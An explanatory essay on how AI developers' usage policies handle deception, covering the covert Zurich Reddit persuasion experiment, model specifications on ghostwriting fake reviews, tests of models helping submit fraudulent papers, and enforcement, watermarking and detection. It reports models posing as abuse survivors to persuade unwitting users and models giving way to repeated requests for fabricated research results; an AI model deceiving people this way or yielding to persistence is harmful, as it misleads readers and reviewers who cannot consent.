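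Anthropic's June 2024 policy, in force throughout the experiment, still contained its authorship clause and its ban on convincing people that they were communicating with a person. The researchers broke both rules, which the experiment required.

OpenAI revised its policy on 29 January 2025, midway through the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed report that the revised version restricted false online engagement and required disclosure to people interacting with an automated system. OpenAI says the revision clarified what the law prohibits, so these rules probably applied before January too. The policy effective in November 2026 does not explicitly include either rule, and OpenAI would now have to treat a similar experiment as "deceit".

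OpenAI's authorship clause is harder to apply because it appeared in the terms for individuals. The researchers had customised GPT-4o, which suggests that they used the API under business terms.

The archive doesn't record which model wrote each comment, so outsiders can't tell which policy applied to it. Any of the three models might have written the false rape testimony.

### Whether disclosure would have defeated the experiment

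The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules. They argued that labelling the comments as AI would have "rendered the study unfeasible" and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. BGR reports that they also called the study low-risk and said it could help communities resist malicious campaigns.

A comment labeled "written by AI" tests how people respond to a machine they know about, but anyone running a covert campaign would leave the label off. Laboratory studies also have a weakness, because paid volunteers know they are being watched and may argue less stubbornly than they would at home.

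But a study can hide which comments come from a machine while still telling participants that they are in a study. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), researchers obtained participants' informed consent and told them at the end whether a human or an AI had tried to persuade them. Consent also lets researchers contact participants again to measure whether persuasion lasts, which a count of deltas cannot do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of its conversations remained after a month.

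Even research on harmful persuasion can be open about using AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) did not conceal the AI from participants. It warned them that some information might be inaccurate, and corrected the false claims before anyone exposed to them left.

None of these designs reproduces an argument between strangers who don't know they are being studied. An experiment run with the moderators' permission would have come closer, but the moderators say they would have refused. A reader of Retraction Watch's article suggested that the researchers could have set up their own forum with looser rules, but conceded that it might not have attracted enough people. So the researchers may well have had to choose between this experiment and a less realistic one. The added realism benefited science in general, but it came from studying users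 who had joined a forum that promised them human opponents.

The researchers' defence is weakest on the invented identities. They may have had to leave out that AI wrote the comments, but they did not need a model to claim to be a rape survivor. More than half of the archived comments adopted no identity, and the sample reply in the researchers' draft is an ordinary argument about teachers' pay. They could have instructed the models never to claim personal experience. This would also have improved the science. The draft gives no separate success rate for comments with false testimony, so readers cannot tell whether the models argued well or simply told more affecting stories than people who were limited to their own.

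One of the prompts makes the appeal to necessity harder to accept. The researchers used a model to profile users and told it that it need not worry about ethics or privacy because the users had "provided informed consent", although none of them had.

A developer would also have trouble writing the researchers' argument into a usage policy, because every covert campaign depends on concealment. A consultant who forges letters to a regulator could say just as truthfully that disclosure would defeat his purpose. The researchers had a different motive and admitted the deception afterwards, but a company can consider these differences only if someone explains the plan beforehand. The Zurich draft mentions approval from a university committee, but no request to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

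## How the rules are enforced, and what assistants refuse to write

Two people send a chatbot the same request for a 90-word, four-star review of some walking boots that are comfortable but slow to dry. Nadia has worn the boots for a month, while Owen sells them and will post the review under an invented customer's name. As with coursework, the model has no reason to treat the identical requests differently. Owen's deception happens later, on a shopping site that the chatbot's developer doesn't run.

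Asking users to explain themselves helps only a little, because Owen can claim to be a customer. Demanding proof of purchase would annoy Nadia, and Owen could provide it anyway because he has boots and receipts in his stockroom.

Developers can still act at several points. They can train the model to refuse some requests, screen requests and replies automatically, look for patterns in an account's history, follow up on reports from outsiders, and suspend the customer. A company that waits has more evidence, but by then some people may already have bought boots because of Owen's review.

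### What the model specifications ask of a ghostwriter

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, respect for people's agency, and care. OpenAI treats the first as the foundation, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reports. If Owen reveals his plan, the first two values conflict, because writing the review would serve his intent but harm shoppers.

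The honesty value is harder to apply to ghostwriting. In CNA's summary, models should be transparent about what they know and do not know, a requirement that mainly concerns what a model tells its own user. When GPT writes "I've worn these for a month" for Nadia to post, "I" refers to Nadia, not GPT. If GPT's honesty rules governed every sentence it drafted, it couldn't write a wedding speech or a villain's lines in a play. Harm to shoppers is the better reason to refuse Owen, whether or not the draft counts as a lie by the model.

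A model can also deceive the person it writes for. Suppose GPT adds to Nadia's review that the boots survived a wet week in Wales, which she never mentioned, and she posts it without noticing. An example in the new Spec about comparing job offers suggests a remedy. Infobae reports that GPT may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. For a review, the same approach would mean checking the Wales detail with Nadia before she posts it.

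OpenAI also limits how far GPT may overrule its user. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for the user's. If the user is writing an angry email, for example, GPT may point out that they could regret sending it, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This limit is sensible when a bad letter would mostly harm the sender. It is less useful in Owen's case, because the harm falls on shoppers who have no say in the conversation.

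The law may give GPT a firmer reason to refuse Owen. According to thezvi, the revision puts more emphasis on legal violations when it explains the purpose of root-level instructions, which have the highest authority and can come only from the Spec. Businesses that fake reviews break the law in the United States and the UK, so Owen's request could fall within that purpose if he admits who he is. An essay that breaks only a course rule would have to count as some other kind of harm to fall within it.

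Companies that build products on GPT can set their own instructions within OpenAI's limits, and their users can direct the model within the limits set by both. For example, a boot retailer could tell GPT to write reviews using only details the customer has typed in. GPT would still write the customer's review, but it would not add an invented detail such as a week in Wales.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a written set of principles intended to guide the model's behaviour. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. It is easier to check whether a model has followed a rule than whether it has used good judgement. A model that relies more on judgement may better handle a ghostwriting request that nobody foresaw, but users will find its refusals harder to predict.

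Both documents describe how a developer wants its model to behave, and a model may not always behave that way. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the revised Spec and is exploring new ways to train them.

### Tests with fraudulent research papers

In January 2026, Alexander Alemi and Paul Ginsparg published a test of how readily 13 models would help people submit junk or fraudulent papers to arXiv. Ginsparg, a physicist at Cornell University, founded arXiv. Alemi is a researcher at Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes the test, which has not been peer reviewed.

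The prompts fell into five classes, ranked by how malicious they were. At the innocent end, someone with ideas about gravity asked where regular people could post their physics theories. At the malicious end, a user wanted to ruin a competitor's reputation by submitting obviously flawed papers to arXiv under the competitor's name, which is impersonation under all of the developers' definitions. Another prompt asked for a machine learning paper with "completely made-up benchmark results". A language model judged how much each reply helped the user.

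When asked only once, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request. The testers also ran longer conversations in which the user gave simple replies such as "can you tell me more", and every model eventually helped with at least some requests, either by doing what the user wanted or by giving information that could help the user do it. Versions of Claude resisted most, while versions of Grok and early versions of GPT resisted least.

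One-off tests can be falsely reassuring. If a model complied with 10% of fraudulent requests and each attempt were independent, a user who tried six times would succeed at least once 47% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because earlier refusals can affect the model's later responses, but a persistent user still gets more chances than a single-question test allows for.

Grok-4 resisted some prompts at first. But in one instance it answered the request for made-up benchmark results with what it called a "completely fictional machine learning paper", including fake data. That label was honest towards the user but would not protect a journal's reviewers, because anyone who meant to deceive them would delete it before submitting.

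The ranking of the models calls for some caution, because Claude Code, an assistant made by Anthropic, did most of the designing and running of the test, and Anthropic's models did best. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, though it does not show that the result is wrong. "Helping with some requests" is also a loose measure, because not every request was malicious. A model that directed the amateur physicist to a suitable discussion forum would have done nothing wrong.

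Anthropic ran a similar test before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It used a stricter criterion, counting how often a model produced content that someone could use fraudulently.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Alemi and Ginsparg, single requests | Refused or redirected all of them |
| Versions of Claude | Alemi and Ginsparg, repeated requests | Most resistant, but helped with some |
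| Versions of Grok and early GPT | Alemi and Ginsparg, repeated requests | Least resistant |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own | Usable fraudulent content about 1% of the time |
| Grok-3 | Anthropic's own | Usable fraudulent content more than 30% of the time |

The percentages come from a company comparing its new model with a competitor's older one. They also can't be compared with Alemi and Ginsparg's results, because the two tests counted different things.

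OpenAI's models have changed a lot since then. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, records that OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 and released two GPT-6.2 models to programmers in November. The GPT-5 result is therefore a poor guide to what a ChatGPT user would get now. But older models can remain in use longer in other companies' products. Programmers, for example, kept access to GPT-5.5 after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

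A test that counted only refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused everyone, including Nadia. Developers do measure wrongful refusals. According to Klyman, Anthropic checked whether Claude 3 refused harmless prompts because it mistook them for breaches of the company's usage policy. A good test of fake reviews would pair honest requests with dishonest ones and include enough context for a careful reader to tell them apart. Without that context, a refusal would show only that the model is cautious about reviews in general.

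Most evidence on whether models will write fake reviews and personas comes from experiments that were not designed to test refusals. Meng and colleagues had a model write the fake product reviews that their participants failed to spot. In the Zurich experiment, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta posed as trauma counsellors and abuse survivors. These experiments show that researchers could get models to write such text, but not how often models would refuse an ordinary user.

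### Screening and the history of an account

Developers enforce some rules before anyone makes a request, by filtering the training data. Klyman notes that OpenAI removed some of the material its policies forbid, such as inappropriate erotic content, from GPT-4's training data. Filtering can't work for fake reviews, because they look like real ones and a model can learn to write them from honest reviews.

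Automated filters can catch requests that the model would have answered. Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that block or limit some outputs, and a separate team monitors for breaches of its policy. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers, and its examples of misuse include using generated content for "frauds, scams or other deceptive actions". A filter is good at finding a request that is suspicious in itself, such as one for a forged endorsement from a named minister, but it would be little help with the request about the boots, which contains nothing suspicious.

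An account's history can reveal more than any single request, as Rytr's records did. Owen is much easier to identify if he asks for 300 reviews of the same boots in one afternoon, each written as if by a different customer.

Anthropic also prohibits customers from opening several accounts to avoid detection, or using them to send "identical or similar inputs" that break its policy. If Owen split his requests among ten accounts, that would be a separate breach, and Anthropic could prove it from its own records without finding a published review.

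Agents carry out tasks as well as write text, which lets the developer see more of the deception. If Owen asks an agent to register 20 customers on the shopping site and post a review from each, the model fills in the forms. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) forbids using agents to manage multiple accounts in order to evade detection, to generate artificial engagement through likes or comments, or to impersonate individuals "without their consent". This impersonation rule explicitly mentions consent, whereas the impersonation clauses in the usage policy depend on false attribution. Anthropic's customers are responsible for what their agents do in a browser or a connected program, so Owen would be responsible for the reviews his agent posted.

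Closer monitoring intrudes on the privacy of honest users. People ask chatbots to draft condolence letters, complaints about their employers and messages to estranged relatives. A company that checked all of these for deceit would collect much private information about people who had deceived nobody, and its staff would still often be unable to tell whether a letter was sincere.

### Outside reports, penalties and published figures

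Outsiders may know things the developer doesn't. A shopping site might notice that 40 reviewers share a computer, and a customer might discover that a reviewer does not exist. Mistral AI asks anyone who finds content that violates its policy to report it, and promises to investigate. But a shopper who suspects a review rarely knows which company's model wrote it, if any did. She would do better complaining to the shopping site, which can remove the review and see who posted it.

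When Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product, by email or both, and the notice includes a link for appeals. After repeated violations, it may restrict the person's use of its AI products, their Google account or both. An account restriction could be harsher than a chatbot ban, since many people use their Google account for email and files.

Limiting use may be a better penalty than a ban when the evidence is uncertain. A limit of five reviews a day would make no difference to Nadia, but would ruin a business that sold them by the thousand. Anthropic forbids banned customers from returning through a new account or someone else's. Suspending an account doesn't remove published reviews, so even if Anthropic caught Owen, his would stay up until the shopping site took them down.

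Anthropic promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but its policy includes no promise to report deception or to tell the people who were deceived. A shopper could therefore keep relying on a deceptive review long after Anthropic had suspended its author.

Klyman found in 2024 that developers were rarely open about how they enforced their policies. Google's explanation of its enforcement, for example, describes the procedure but includes no figures for notices, restrictions or appeals. A total number of suspensions would be of limited use, because nearly all of them might be for spam or stolen payment cards, and even a fraud category would mix fake reviews with phishing. To judge how well a company protects readers, outsiders would need separate counts for fake reviews, impersonation and false personas, along with the share of suspensions reversed on appeal. OpenAI's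 reports on covert influence operations are more relevant, but they cover organised campaigns rather than individual essays or reviews.

In most places, the law does little to make providers enforce their policies. Klyman explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on the models. It does not require providers to enforce those policies. China's 2023 interim measures go further and require providers to act against illegal uses with steps such as warnings, reduced functions and suspension. However, stricter enforcement can shut out researchers who need to study misuse and block people with good reasons for an unusual request.

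### Proving afterwards that a model wrote a text

A statistical watermark can make AI authorship easier to prove. A model usually has several suitable words to choose from as it writes. In a simple design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each step, and the developer makes the model slightly favour one half. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can count how many of its words come from the favoured halves.

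A person who wrote a 200-word review would use about 100 favoured words by chance. The watermark might raise the number to 130, which a person would reach by chance less than once in 10,000 reviews. The method is much less reliable on short texts. At the same rate, a watermarked 20-word review would contain 13 favoured words, and a person would use at least that many about 13% of the time.

The watermark is also harder to detect when people edit a text heavily or when the subject leaves little choice of words. A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because it may come from a model that doesn't apply one. Nadia's honest review and Owen's fake one would carry the same watermark, so it can't show which is deceptive.

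Text detectors need no key. They compare a text's vocabulary and sentence patterns with typical human and machine writing, then estimate which it resembles more. The error rate of a well-designed watermark can be calculated in advance, but a detector's has to be measured on real writers, and a rate measured on one group may not hold for another. Someone who naturally writes in a chatbot's even, formal style is more likely to be falsely accused. Detectors also go out of date as models change, and they can miss AI text, as may have happened with Margaux Blanchard's article in Wired.

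Small error rates add up for people who are tested often. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and a student submits 40 over her degree, she has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because the same features of her style might trigger the detector each time, so some students would be flagged repeatedly and others never.

A student accused because of a detector's score has to prove that she did not use a chatbot, which is much harder than proving that she did. Early drafts and notes help, and so does explaining her argument in conversation, but she may have kept no drafts and may be nervous in front of a panel. Even if the panel clears her, she has spent weeks under suspicion. A detector's score is therefore at most a reason to ask questions, and a weak one when nothing else about the essay is odd.

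ArXiv has adopted a stricter standard of proof. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv can suspend authors for a year for submitting unchecked language model output, but only with "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples of such evidence include references to nonexistent papers and notes left by the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

Readers can check this kind of evidence themselves, without trusting a detector. It also shows that nobody checked the paper, which is the author's real failing. An author who used a model throughout and verified every claim would leave no such traces and arguably deserves no penalty. But a careful fraudster wouldn't leave them either, so the standard that protects innocent authors also misses invented data in a tidy paper.

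### Models outside the developer's control

Screening, account histories and suspension depend on requests passing through a service that the developer runs or supervises. If Owen runs a downloaded model on his own computer, the only safeguards left are what the model learned in training and the terms of its licence.

Mistral AI openly accepts this limit by excluding its open-source models from its usage policy. The exclusion fits one of the company's stated principles, that technology should be "as neutral as possible". A rule would also add little where Mistral can't monitor compliance.

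Mistral's policy also excludes products that run on its partners' infrastructure. This is harder to explain on practical grounds, because somebody runs those services and could act on a complaint. Anthropic's policy covers customers of cloud providers. Someone who uses a Mistral model through a partner may still have to follow that partner's rules. Klyman notes that contracts between developers and distributors often restrict use, but that it is unclear how far they alter the developers' own policies.

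Meta instead attaches its rules for Llama to the licence, so they can spread widely. Klyman reported in 2024 that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used the Llama 2 licence. But to enforce its rules against Owen, Meta would first have to find the fake review, connect it to him and show that a Llama model wrote it. It would then have to decide that a fake review of a pair of boots justified a lawsuit.

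Strict rules on hosted services may therefore push the most determined deceivers towards downloaded models, while honest customers still face mistaken refusals. How many deceivers would switch is uncertain. Someone who sells fake reviews for a living has a strong reason to install a language model, but a shopkeeper who wants one flattering review probably won't bother.
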